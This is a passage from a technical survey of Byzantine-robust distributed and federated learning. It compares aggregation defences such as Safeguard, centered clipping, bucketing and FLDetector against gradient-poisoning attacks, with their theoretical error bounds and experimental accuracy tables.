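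The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues found a simple attack that exploits this. Four of ten workers behave honestly for most of the run, but for five consecutive passes through the data they multiply their gradients by −5. The average of all ten messages is then about −1.4 times the true gradient, so the model moves in the direction that increases the loss. The attackers' sums stay within the limit because it allows for the noise of an entire run, and the attack uses all of that allowance in a short period. When the attack began in the first 75 passes, the model's parameters diverged within one pass. When it began after pass 120, accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40%.

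### Safeguard

SafeguardSGD, or Safeguard for short, prevents this by limiting what a worker can accumulate within a shorter period. The server keeps two sums for each worker, one over a short window of T₀ rounds and one over a longer window of T₁ rounds, and restarts each sum when its window ends. Each round works as follows:

1. The server adds the new gradients to the sums of all workers it still trusts.
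2. For each window, it picks a reference worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of the workers' sums.
3. It marks for removal any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold from the reference.
4. It updates the model with the average gradient of all workers trusted at the start of the round. The removals take effect in the next round.

The factor of two in the third step fixes a small gap in the 2018 method, which uses the same threshold to choose the reference and to remove workers. If the reference is Byzantine, an honest worker can be up to twice that threshold away from it.

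With only one window, Safeguard provably reaches ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε within on the order of (δ² + 1/n)/ε⁴ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Theorem VI gives (δ + 1/n)/ε⁴ for worker momentum, without the aggregator's constant c. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, the first expression is a third of the second, although the hidden constants could easily outweigh that difference.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues use the second window to prove a stronger result, since a small gradient can also occur at a saddle point. They add random noise to the updates and prove that the model reaches an approximate local minimum, where the gradient is at most ε and the curvature is at least −√ε in every direction. The proof needs a longer window because escaping from a saddle point takes more rounds than descending a slope. The bound on the number of rounds is also proportional to the number of parameters, which makes it very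 large for a neural network.

After each restart, the attackers can again push up to the threshold. Each threshold grows roughly with the square root of its window's length, so the longer window limits a steady push more strictly, to about 1/√T₁ per round. A fixed window therefore leaves an error floor, just as a fixed β does for worker momentum. In the theorem, the windows lengthen as the target ε shrinks, which lowers the floor.

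Like the 2018 method, Safeguard assumes that noise from honest workers never exceeds V. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise, whereas their own proof needs only bounded variance. The objection applies to the theorem as stated, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that the results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability of noise longer than s is at most 2exp(−s²/(2V²)). That condition allows normal noise but not the long-tailed noise on which the median fails.

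### Safeguard's own experiments

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. One window covered one pass through the data and the other covered six. Training with only the honest gradients reached 91.7% accuracy. The other defences in the experiment were the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample held by the server.

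| Attack | Safeguard | Best other defence | Attackers that Safeguard excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, z = 0.3 | 91.8% | 33.4% | All |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 70.9% | All |
| Gradient from 1,000 rounds earlier | 91.4% | 79.3% | None |
| False labels | 92.4% | 91.7% | None |
| Reversed gradient times 0.6 | 89.3% | 74.5% | None |
| Reversed gradient times 0.7 | 92.1% | 33.4% | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs |

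Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, Safeguard excluded all four attackers within 150 rounds, less than a third of one pass. After 100 rounds, the sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while those of an honest worker and an attacker were at least 12.5 apart. This agrees with a simple calculation. If honest noise has standard deviation σ, two honest sums differ by about 14σ after 100 rounds. The attackers' push of 0.3σ per round adds up to 30σ, which puts them about 31σ from an honest worker, 2.2 times the distance between two honest workers.

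The most damaging attack was one that Allen-Zhu and colleagues tuned against their own method. When four workers send −0.6 times the gradient, the average still points in the right direction but has only 36% of its normal length. The attack stayed below the thresholds and lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8 on CIFAR-100. It slows training without adding a steady push in a new direction, so it does not test how much damage such a push could do just below the thresholds.

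The comparison exaggerates Safeguard's advantage. Krum and the tested version of the geometric median each return one worker's gradient, which is much noisier than an average over several workers. Plain averaging reached 81.4% under the reversed-gradient attack, more than any of the four other defences. None of those defences used worker momentum either.

### The burst test

Karimireddy and colleagues, who designed centered clipping, ran the direct comparison between it and Safeguard. They used the test in which four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Centered clipping withstood this attack even without momentum. The attack began in round 1 or round 2,000 of training on CIFAR-10. Safeguard detected these workers but had already included their messages in that round's update, because removals take effect only in the next round. With a learning rate of 0.1,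 that update moved each parameter by about two million, and training did not recover.

Safeguard as published does have this failure, but it is easy to fix. In a footnote to their noise assumption, Allen-Zhu and colleagues say the server can add a check, like the one in the 2018 method, to catch any worker whose gradient is more than 2V from the majority. The 2018 method excludes such a worker before the update.

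Shortening very long messages would be safer than removing their senders. Under the skewed noise that makes the median fail, the largest value from 20 honest workers over 1,000 rounds would be about 27, although the mean is 1.5. A strict check on single messages could permanently remove the honest worker that sent it. The same value would hardly stand out in a sum over 1,000 rounds, because honest noise alone gives that sum a standard deviation of about 27.

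The burst test also doesn't measure how well either method handles small steady pushes, the threat both were meant to counter. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested Safeguard against such a push, and Karimireddy and colleagues tested centered clipping with momentum against one, but neither group compared the two methods under this kind of attack.

### FLDetector and the consistent attacker

FLDetector, a defence for federated learning, compares each worker's updates with its earlier ones. An honest worker computes all its updates from the same local data, so they should change predictably as the model changes. Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, explain that FLDetector treats inconsistency over several rounds as a sign of attack because most attackers invent their updates without following the training procedure.

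PoisonedFL defeats this check by pushing each parameter in the same direction throughout the run. The table shows the model's error rate with FLDetector in place. Min-Max and Min-Sum are two older attacks that receive the updates of all honest workers.

| Dataset | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.7% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 90.0% |
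| FashionMNIST | 20.6% | 20.7% | 22.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Purchase | 16.7% | 37.1% | 100.0% | 38.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FEMNIST | 30.0% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 91.3% |

Four other attacks, including the Fang attack and MPAF, barely changed the error under FLDetector, which was built to find such erratic attackers. But FLDetector also failed against Min-Max and Min-Sum on most datasets, although neither was designed to be consistent over time. Both add a scaled perturbation to the honest average, so their updates probably change about as smoothly as honest ones.

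A server could instead look for workers that are too consistent. Xie and colleagues tried this by comparing the signs of each worker's updates over several rounds. They then changed the PoisonedFL attack to flip a small random share of the signs in each round. The modified attack evaded the detector and lost little of its effect.

FLDetector classes a constant push as normal, but in Safeguard the same push moves a worker's sum away from the others. Safeguard might therefore do better against PoisonedFL, but Xie and colleagues did not include it among the eight defences they tested. Safeguard's theory also assumes that all workers share the same data and take part in every round, and neither was true in most of those tests.

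FLDetector also works less well when honest workers have different data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that, for this reason, it often failed to identify malicious workers accurately during training. The paper's own method, FLForensics, instead traces the attackers after an attack, using stored checkpoints and an input that the poisoned model misclassified. It identified malicious workers with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in all the paper's experiments. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest workers as malicious, while a simpler variant that used only the misclassified input flagged at least eight. FLForensics can't prevent the initial damage, and the server has to store the checkpoints.

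### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors track different signals, but several still treat erratic behaviour as the sign of an attacker. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) proposes Fed-ADR, which uses a relation between gradients at two nearby models:

∇fᵢ(x_new) = ∇fᵢ(x_old) + H(x_new − x_old)

H is the average curvature of worker i's loss between the two models. The server compares the change in each worker's update with the change in the model, combines the results over a sliding window into a score for each worker, and groups the workers by score. It excludes the suspects from later rounds and marks the window as compromised, because the model already includes their updates. A recovery step follows, because retraining from scratch without the excluded workers would take a lot of computation.

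*STAR-FL* (2026) predicts each worker's next update from a moving average of its earlier ones. Worker momentum uses much the same average, but here the server computes it and uses it to judge the worker. The server groups the workers by how closely their updates match the predictions and flags the smaller group. *STAR-FL* considers an attack in which malicious workers plant a backdoor every third round and behave normally in between, which makes their updates inconsistent. But an attacker who poisons every round in the same way would match its own average well. Flagging the smaller group also risks excluding honest workers whose data are unusual.

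*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) relies on the loss that each worker reports. When a malicious worker began to manipulate its reported loss, the loss spiked, and the server reduced that worker's weight for several rounds. A reduced weight is easier to reverse than exclusion. But an attacker can report a plausible loss while sending a false update. Karimireddy and colleagues had already criticized reputation schemes for trusting workers to report correct statistics.

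*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) uses a collective record in its method, FedMAST, which compares new updates with a frozen or rolling baseline of updates that the server accepted earlier. Because the baseline is collective, an attacker gains nothing from agreeing with its own past. A rolling baseline could still drift if the server accepts slightly false updates round after round, and a frozen one becomes outdated as training proceeds. FedMAST switches off some of its comparisons when most of the current workers are far from the baseline. This guards against an outdated baseline but also lets a large group of attackers disable those comparisons.

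### Excluding workers or limiting them

If the server identifies the attackers correctly, excluding them removes their influence completely, which is why Safeguard could match training without attackers under *A Little Is Enough*. However, the server may exclude an honest worker. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal a high-risk decision and say that resetting the list of suspects makes the result sensitive to the length of the window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested resets every three or six passes and found that Safeguard still performed well under *A Little Is Enough*. Resets also let a worker return after a temporary fault.

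Both methods need a measure of how much workers' messages normally vary. Karimireddy and colleagues criticized Safeguard for using different thresholds against different attacks, but this seems to refer to an early version of the paper. In the final version, the server calculates the threshold in each round. It finds the smallest distance S within which some worker's sum has a majority of the other workers' sums. It then excludes every worker whose sum is farther from that worker's sum than 1.5 times the larger of S and 5. The constant 5 comes from the length of gradients at the start of training, so it depends on the scale of the loss, as the fixed clipping radius τ does. Unlike the default τ, S adapts to the workers' messages.

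Safeguard needs much more server memory than centered clipping. It stores two sums for every worker, each a vector the size of the model, whereas centered clipping stores only the last aggregate and has the workers store their own momentum. For a 72-billion-parameter model with 20 workers and four bytes per number, Safeguard's sums would take up about 11.5 terabytes. The server also needs access to each worker's individual gradients, so it cannot use secure aggregation to hide them.

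## When honest workers hold different data

A steady push stands out in a worker's record only because honest workers with the same data agree once their noise averages out. Phones, hospitals and companies that train a model together rarely hold the same data. Each honest worker i then has its own loss fᵢ and its own true gradient, and the aim is to minimize f, the average of the honest workers' losses. In their paper on bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues measure this heterogeneity by a constant ζ²:

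average over honest workers of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

Momentum averages away gradient noise, but the differences that ζ² measures persist.

### What momentum leaves behind

Suppose σ and ζ are both 1. The expected squared distance between two honest raw gradients is then about 2σ² + 2ζ² = 4. Worker momentum at β = 0.99 removes almost all of the noise but none of the lasting difference between workers, so the distance falls only to 2.01. An attacker's shift of a quarter of a standard deviation from the honest mean, as in *A Little Is Enough*, is then still 0.25, compared with 0.018 when all workers have the same data.

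Byzantine workers can skew the messages the server receives while following the protocol exactly. For example, a model with one parameter x might have ten honest workers with the gradient μx + 1 and ten with μx − 1, so their average loss is lowest at x = 0. At that point, the honest momenta settle at +1 and −1 as the noise vanishes. If five Byzantine workers train on the first group's data, the server receives 15 messages near +1 and 10 near −1, and the Byzantine workers' records look just like those of the honest workers they imitate.

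The plain average is 0.2, but the median lies near +1, and momentum widens this gap. In a large group with the same proportions and σ = 1, the median is 0.28 for raw gradients, 0.78 at β = 0.9 and 0.93 at β = 0.99. Noise makes the two groups' values overlap, which moves the median towards the average, and momentum reduces that noise. With μ = 0.1, the model ends up close to x = −10, the best point for the first group alone.

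Centered clipping gives a result between these. If the server keeps iterating, a radius τ of 1.2 or more gives the plain average, 0.2. A smaller radius gives 1 − 2τ/3, which is 0.6 for τ = 0.6 and 0.93 for τ = 0.1. This is another reason small radii do badly when honest workers hold different data.

Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack to exploit this weakness. The attacker watches training for about one pass through the data to find the direction in which honest messages vary most, then has all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker whose messages lie far out in that direction. The server cannot filter out the copies without also rejecting the honest worker's message.

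### Do the momenta drift apart?

Since each worker keeps adding gradients that favor its own data, one might expect the momenta to drift further apart every round. The weights in the running average add up to 1, however, so the difference between two momenta is an average of past gradient differences and cannot exceed the largest of them. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between honest momenta, once the effect of the first round has faded, by

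12ζ² + 24ασ²

The bound does not grow with the number of rounds, so the momenta do not keep drifting apart. Heavier momentum shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so some distance between them remains.

In the usual form of momentum, without the factor α, the differences between workers grow tenfold at β = 0.9 and a hundredfold at β = 0.99, but so does the shared part of the gradient. The clipping radius has to grow too. Karimireddy and colleagues compared radii of 10, 10/√(1 − β) and 10/(1 − β), and 10/(1 − β) usually worked best. It failed at β = 0.99 under label-flipping, which they attribute to the large differences between workers. They recommend β = 0.9.

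### An error floor for every method

Theorem II left a way out for methods that track individual workers. With differing data, Karimireddy and colleagues prove a floor that applies to every method, whatever it remembers. They again compare two problems that look the same to the server:

- In the all-honest problem, a fraction δ of the workers have the gradient μx − ζ/√δ and the rest have μx. The average loss is lowest at x = ζ√δ/μ.
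- In the attacked problem, every honest worker has the gradient μx, so the minimum is at 0. The Byzantine workers act as if they held the unusual data from the all-honest problem.

The same workers send the same messages in every round of both problems, and there is no noise to average away. A complete record of every worker is therefore identical in the two cases. Any output must be at least half the gap from one of the minima, which gives

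‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ δζ²/4

The excess loss is at least δζ²/(8μ). The paper prints a value twice as large because it omits the factor ½ in the loss.

For worker momentum with a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator, Karimireddy and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same dependence on δ and ζ:

average of E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ order of cδζ² + σ√[(LΔ/T)(cδ + 1/n)] + LΔ/T

The last two terms approach zero as the number of rounds grows, as they do for identical data, but the first term depends on neither T nor β. For centered clipping with c = 4,000, the first term is 160ζ² even with one attacker among 25 workers, which is too large to be a useful estimate.

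### Bucketing

A server cannot remove the error floor, but it can use bucketing to avoid the much larger errors of rules that select one group of workers. Bucketing shuffles the messages, divides them into buckets of s and averages each bucket. The server then applies the aggregation rule to these averages. A random bucket usually contains messages from workers with different data, so the averages are more alike than the original messages.

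The expected squared distance between two groups of honest messages falls from ρ² to ρ²/s. But a single Byzantine worker contaminates its whole group, so the contaminated share can rise from δ to about sδ. For 25 workers, the tradeoff is:

| Group size s | Number of groups | Honest spread | Contaminated share, 1 attacker | Contaminated share, 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | ρ² | 4% | 20% |
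| 2 | 13 | ρ²/2 | 8% | up to 38% |
| 3 | 9 | ρ²/3 | 11% | up to 56% |
| 5 | 5 | ρ²/5 | 20% | up to 100% |

With five attackers, even groups of three can leave most of the averages contaminated. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set the group size s to δmax/δ, rounded down. This choice also repairs the median, which without bucketing can have an error of order ρ² however few attackers there are. With s = δmax/δ, the spread becomes δρ²/δmax, so the error is proportional to δ, as the definition of a robust aggregator requires.

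The constants are also much better than for centered clipping. If at most a sixth of the groups are contaminated, the proof for the geometric median gives c = 54. The printed formula gives 18 because it omits a factor of three.

In the two-group example, bucketing workers into random pairs makes the median 0 in about 98% of rounds, whereas without bucketing it is always near +1. Attackers can adapt by sending very large values instead of copies. If the attackers are in five different pairs, the median is the second-highest of the eight clean averages, which is +1 more than half the time.

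Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing on MNIST, sorted by digit so that each worker held images of only a few digits. One test had no attackers, but some digits were up to 500 times rarer than others. The other used balanced data and the mimic attack, with 5 Byzantine workers among 25. The table gives accuracy without bucketing and with groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
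|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Bucketing helped the medians and Krum most. Centered clipping did almost as well without it, but its results are so close to those of plain averaging that the radius of 10 may have clipped very little. Workers in these two tests did not use momentum. In further tests with other attacks, Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough when workers held different data, and that adding bucketing improved almost every rule.

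### Nearest-neighbour mixing and momentum screening

Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky shuffle in bucketing can group the messages badly even when every gradient is exact. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies an ordinary aggregation rule. In the two-group example, messages at +1 move to 0.5 and those at −1 move to 0, so the median falls from 1 to 0.5. If the original rule is (f, κ)-robust, the combined rule has a robustness coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For Krum with one attacker among 25 workers, mixing lowers the bound on this coefficient from 6.3 to 2.4, but when more than about a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, the bound is no better than for Krum alone. With worker momentum, the error again falls to a floor of order δζ².

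In practice, the gains were larger than this bound guarantees. Allouah and colleagues trained on very unevenly divided MNIST data with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and β = 0.9. They ran five attacks and recorded the highest accuracy reached in each run. Across four aggregation rules, each rule's worst result under any attack ranged from 70% to 79% with mixing, 36% to 43% with bucketing, and 10% to 58% with neither. However, under *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. The tests did not include centered clipping.

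A stricter assumption about the data allows a smaller error. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, limit how far any single honest worker's true gradient may be from the average:

‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ζmax for every honest worker i and every x

In Momentum Screening, the method of Murata and colleagues, workers send their momenta to the server. The server keeps a message only if at least half of all messages lie within a radius τ of it, then averages those it keeps. The radius must be of order ζmax plus an allowance for noise, so the server does not need to know δ. The remaining squared error is of order δ²ζmax², and they prove that no method can improve on this order under their assumption.

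This result is consistent with the earlier floor because the unusual workers in that proof's all-honest problem lie about ζ/√δ from the average, which makes δ²ζmax² about δζ². Momentum Screening has the better guarantee only when no worker is such an outlier, meaning that δ is below (ζ/ζmax)² up to constant factors. ζmax is much larger than ζ if 19 workers have random samples of CIFAR-10 and one has a single class, but closer to ζ if every worker has two random classes. Murata and colleagues measured ζmax/ζ at roughly 1 to 3 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a federated dataset. A ratio of 3 limits the advantage to Byzantine shares below about 11%.

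The result also depends heavily on the radius τ. In the two-group example, any τ below 2 makes the server discard the messages from all ten honest workers at −1, because fewer than half of all messages lie within τ of theirs. With τ = 2, the server keeps every message and returns 0.2. The attackers can raise this to 0.6 by sending 3, which is close enough to the honest workers at +1 that the server still keeps it.

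### Recent tests of centered clipping

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, tested centered clipping with 200 workers. They divided the workers into ten groups and gave each group 90% of the examples of one class. They tuned τ between 0.1 and 10, used one clipping iteration and formed buckets of two. Their training settings include no worker momentum, so the results are about clipping alone. With 30% of the workers Byzantine, accuracy was:

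| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Centered clipping | Clipping with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, false labels | 67.7% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| MNIST, reversed gradients | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 86.9% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, two attacks in succession | 71.5% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 48.6% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed gradients | 10.0% | 53.5% | 52.1% |

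Clipping made a large difference only against reversed gradients on CIFAR-10, and even there accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when 40% of the workers were Byzantine. In the other tests, its accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging. If the clipping radius was too large to clip many messages, that would explain both this similarity and why bucketing changed so little, since averaging the averages of equal-sized groups gives the plain average.

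Other defences did much better against false labels. Bulyan reached 87.0% on MNIST and 60.0% on CIFAR-10. Parsa and colleagues' method, which learns a weight for each worker during training, reached 88.3% and 62.4%.

False labels are unusual because plain averaging can be a reasonable defence against them. A worker that trains normally on false labels cannot send an arbitrary message. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a worker's gradient lies within a distance A of the true average. If the workers' data differ strongly, A is about as large as ξ, the greatest distance of any honest worker's gradient from that average.

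The plain average then has a squared error of at most δ²A², while the guarantee for centered clipping is of order δξ². If δ = 0.1 and A = ξ, these bounds are 0.01ξ² and 0.1ξ², leaving out the unknown constant in the clipping bound. Peng and colleagues compared averaging with robust rules in a network of ten workers that exchanged models with their neighbours. Each worker held images of one MNIST digit, and one worker had false labels. In one of two network layouts, a weighted average clearly outperformed centered clipping and four other robust rules. This advantage depends on the attacker following the protocol.

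### When the floor disappears

The floor exists because honest workers still disagree at the best shared model. A sufficiently large model may fit every worker's data at once, so that all their gradients vanish together. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this case by replacing the fixed ζ² with a bound that shrinks during training:

average over honest workers of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ B²‖∇f(x)‖²

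If B² is below 1/(60cδ), worker momentum again converges without a floor. This condition is demanding. With one attacker among 25 workers, B must be below about 0.09 for the geometric median with bucketing and 0.01 for centered clipping. For centered clipping, this means the workers' gradients can typically differ from the average by only about 1% of its length. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that one can always choose a smaller B² by also allowing a fixed ζ², but this brings back the floor. They found, though, that B² fell as they enlarged the network. Convergence without a floor also requires the aggregation rule to become more precise as the workers converge, which centered clipping with a fixed radius does not do.

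*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the workers' models differ. Each worker fits its own output layer to its own data, and all workers share the layers below it. Workers send momenta only for the shared layers, and the server aggregates those momenta robustly. If the disputed parameter in the two-group example were in the output layer, each group could use its own value.

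Toso and colleagues prove an error bound with no lasting term for differences between workers. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and another shrinks as the number of examples per worker grows. The proof assumes that the same shared layers can suit every honest worker when each has the right output layer, and that each worker fits its output layer exactly in every round. The bound is consistent with the minimum error of order δζ², which applies when every worker uses the same model.

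## Absent workers, changing attackers and training without a server

The convergence proofs for worker momentum also assume that every worker reports in every round, that the same workers stay Byzantine throughout, and that a reliable server combines the messages. But phones go offline, attackers can break into new machines during a run, and volunteers who pool their computers may have no server they all trust.

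### When only a few workers take part

A server that trains with many phones usually contacts a small random sample of them in each round, and Byzantine workers can be a majority of the sample even if they are a small minority overall. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server samples 5. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b workers from a, the number of samples with at least three Byzantine workers is

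C(20, 3) · C(80, 2) + C(20, 4) · C(80, 1) + C(20, 5) = 4,005,504

There are 75,287,520 possible samples, so the chance is 5.3%, or about one round in 19. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 99.6%. Sampling 20 workers lowers the chance per round to 0.008%, or about one round in 12,500.

In a bad round, the Byzantine workers can make a median or Krum return whatever they like. With centered clipping, they can shift the result in one iteration by at most τ times their share of the sample. That share averages 20% over many rounds, so they can move the aggregate by at most 0.2τ on average, the same limit as with full participation. But if the radius τ is fixed, they keep this influence for the whole run.

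### Clipping by the size of the last step

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, tie the radius to the distance the model moved in its last step. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, extends Byz-VR-MARINA to sampled workers. In most rounds, the server takes each worker's difference between its gradients at the new and the previous model and shortens it to at most

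λ = L‖x_new − x_old‖

and adds the robust aggregate of the results to its previous aggregate. Here L is a smoothness constant that holds for every single training example. An honest difference cannot be longer than λ, so clipping leaves honest messages unchanged unless the workers also compress them. If every sampled worker is Byzantine, the aggregate still changes by no more than about λ, and λ shrinks as the model settles.

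Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence to any accuracy when all workers have the same data, even if the server samples only one worker per round. An error floor proportional to ζ² remains when the workers' data differ.

The method still uses the original's occasional rounds with exact gradients. Those rounds need enough workers that the Byzantine share cannot exceed what the aggregation rule tolerates. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the rule tolerates 40%, that means 50 workers. The step size must also be small. If 5% of rounds use exact gradients and the others sample five workers, the allowance for bad rounds alone limits the step size to about 1/(24L). *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* adds an analysis that does not require exact gradients.

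Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on a logistic regression with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine workers. They sampled 4 workers per round, so about 3% of rounds had a Byzantine majority. Under the shift-back attack, the version without clipping stayed at the starting point, while the clipped version converged to the exact solution. The clipped version also needed less total computation than training with all workers in every round.

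For neural networks, they suggest applying the same clipping to worker momentum:

new aggregate = old aggregate + AGG(clipped differences between the momenta and the old aggregate)

If AGG is the plain average, this is centered clipping around the last aggregate, with a radius proportional to the last model step. It is a heuristic, offered without a proof. The last step is η times the last aggregate, so with a multiplier of 1 and η = 0.1, the aggregate can grow by at most 10% per round, and a very short aggregate needs many rounds to recover. The original method avoids this problem because honest gradient differences shrink along with the steps, but differences between momenta need not shrink.

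### Reusing the momenta of absent workers

DeMoA, the method in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoids Byzantine majorities. The server stores each worker's latest momentum and applies the aggregation rule to all n momenta in every round, using fresh ones from the sampled workers and stored ones for the rest. The Byzantine share of the aggregated messages therefore stays at δ, whichever workers the server samples.

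If each worker takes part with probability p, its momentum changes as follows:

m ← (1 − αp)m + αg if the worker takes part, and m ← (1 − αp)m if it does not

With p = α = 0.1, every momentum shrinks by 1% per round, and each worker adds a tenth of a new gradient about once every ten rounds. A new gradient thus gets an average weight of 0.01 per round, which gives a memory of about 100 rounds.

DeMoA shrinks the momentum of an absent worker. The alternative is to leave it unchanged and use the ordinary weights, α and 1 − α, when the worker takes part. The variance of this alternative is α²p(1 − p)‖g − m‖², which is zero when the stored momentum m equals the gradient g. It is therefore less noisy than DeMoA when the gradient is steady. DeMoA's momenta keep fluctuating by about 21% of the gradient's length at p = α = 0.1, even without gradient noise. The paper rejects the alternative because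 it gives the variance as α²p(1 − p)(‖m‖² + ‖g‖²), compared with α²p(1 − p)‖g‖² for DeMoA. That calculation does not account for the fact that a single random draw determines the weights of both m and g.

The extra spread among honest workers shrinks with the gradient, so it does not create an error floor. It does limit the Byzantine share that the proof allows:

δ < 1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p)))

where B again measures how strongly the workers' gradients differ relative to the average gradient. Even for identical data (B = 0) and a good aggregation rule with c = 10, a share of δ = 0.2 at p = 0.1 requires α to be below 0.009.

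With identical data and G honest workers, the main part of the bound on the average squared gradient is of order

σ√[(LΔ/(pT)) · (cδ + 1/G)]

The product pT is the average number of rounds in which a worker takes part. At p = 0.1, training therefore needs ten times as many rounds but about the same number of gradients. When the data differ across workers, the usual floor of order cδζ² remains but does not grow as p falls.

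The main tests used centered clipping with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and five attacks. About 7% of rounds have a Byzantine majority on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, compared with one round in 2,200 on MNIST with p = 0.5. DeMoA reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. FedAvg and FedCM, which aggregate only the sampled workers' gradients or momenta, had a Byzantine majority during the first pass through the CIFAR-10 data and within a few passes on MNIST. The paper reports that both then collapsed. However, their MNIST curves end at the first such round, so they don't show how much accuracy centered clipping would have lost afterwards.

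When workers had identical data, the momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP stayed stable but was less accurate than DeMoA. When their data differed, it sometimes failed completely. It did worst in a test without attackers. DeMoA did poorly with some of the other aggregation rules.

DeMoA suits modest-sized groups of workers that return regularly. If a million phones took turns in samples of 1,000, each would be absent for about 1,000 rounds at a time, and most stored momenta would come from much older versions of the model. The server would also have to store a million vectors the size of the model, and it could not use secure aggregation, because it needs each worker's momentum separately. None of the tests included an attack designed to exploit the stored momenta, although the proof covers any messages that Byzantine workers send.

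### When the attackers change

If the attackers can change in every round, the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues covers every algorithm, because a record of which worker sent what no longer helps. In the all-honest problem behind Theorem II, randomly chosen workers send the rare large values in each round, and an attacker can choose workers the same way. The complete record then has the same distribution in the attacked problem as in the all-honest one, as long as the attacker controls enough workers to fake the large values.

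Changing the attackers less often can still defeat worker momentum, because a worker that becomes honest again still has false gradients in its momentum. Their weight falls to about half after 7 rounds at β = 0.9 and 69 rounds at β = 0.99, and to 1% after 44 and 458 rounds, respectively.

Suppose that 25 workers form five groups, which take turns being Byzantine for 20 rounds each. A Byzantine worker adds the same false vector to its gradient in every round of its turn. After many turns, each group's momentum contains the following share of that vector at the moment when a turn ends:

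| Group's last turn ended | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Just now | 88% | 29% |
| 20 rounds ago | 11% | 23% |
| 40 rounds ago | 1.3% | 19% |
| 60 rounds ago | 0.2% | 16% |
| 80 rounds ago | 0.02% | 13% |

Only a fifth of the workers are Byzantine at any time, but at β = 0.99 all five groups are contaminated, and a median over the workers includes about 19% of the false vector. At β = 0.9, the median includes about 1%. Heavier momentum protects better against small pushes from a fixed set of attackers, but it makes the attack stronger when the attackers change.

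Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, construct an attack that exploits this weakness with on the order of √T changes in a run of T rounds. They also compare how much of the training history different defences rely on. For T = 10,000, leaving out constants, this is the whole run for Byzantine SGD, 316 rounds for Safeguard and 100 rounds for worker momentum.

Their own method, DynaBRO, keeps no gradients from earlier rounds. Instead, the workers sometimes compute many gradients within one round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each worker then computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current model. Let ĝⱼ be the robust aggregate of the workers' averages over 2ʲ gradients. The server updates the model with

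g = ĝ₀ + 2ᴶ(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1})

or with ĝ₀ alone if 2ᴶ exceeds T. The factor 2ᴶ cancels the probability of drawing J, so the expected value of g is

ĝ₀ + (ĝ₁ − ĝ₀) + (ĝ₂ − ĝ₁) + …

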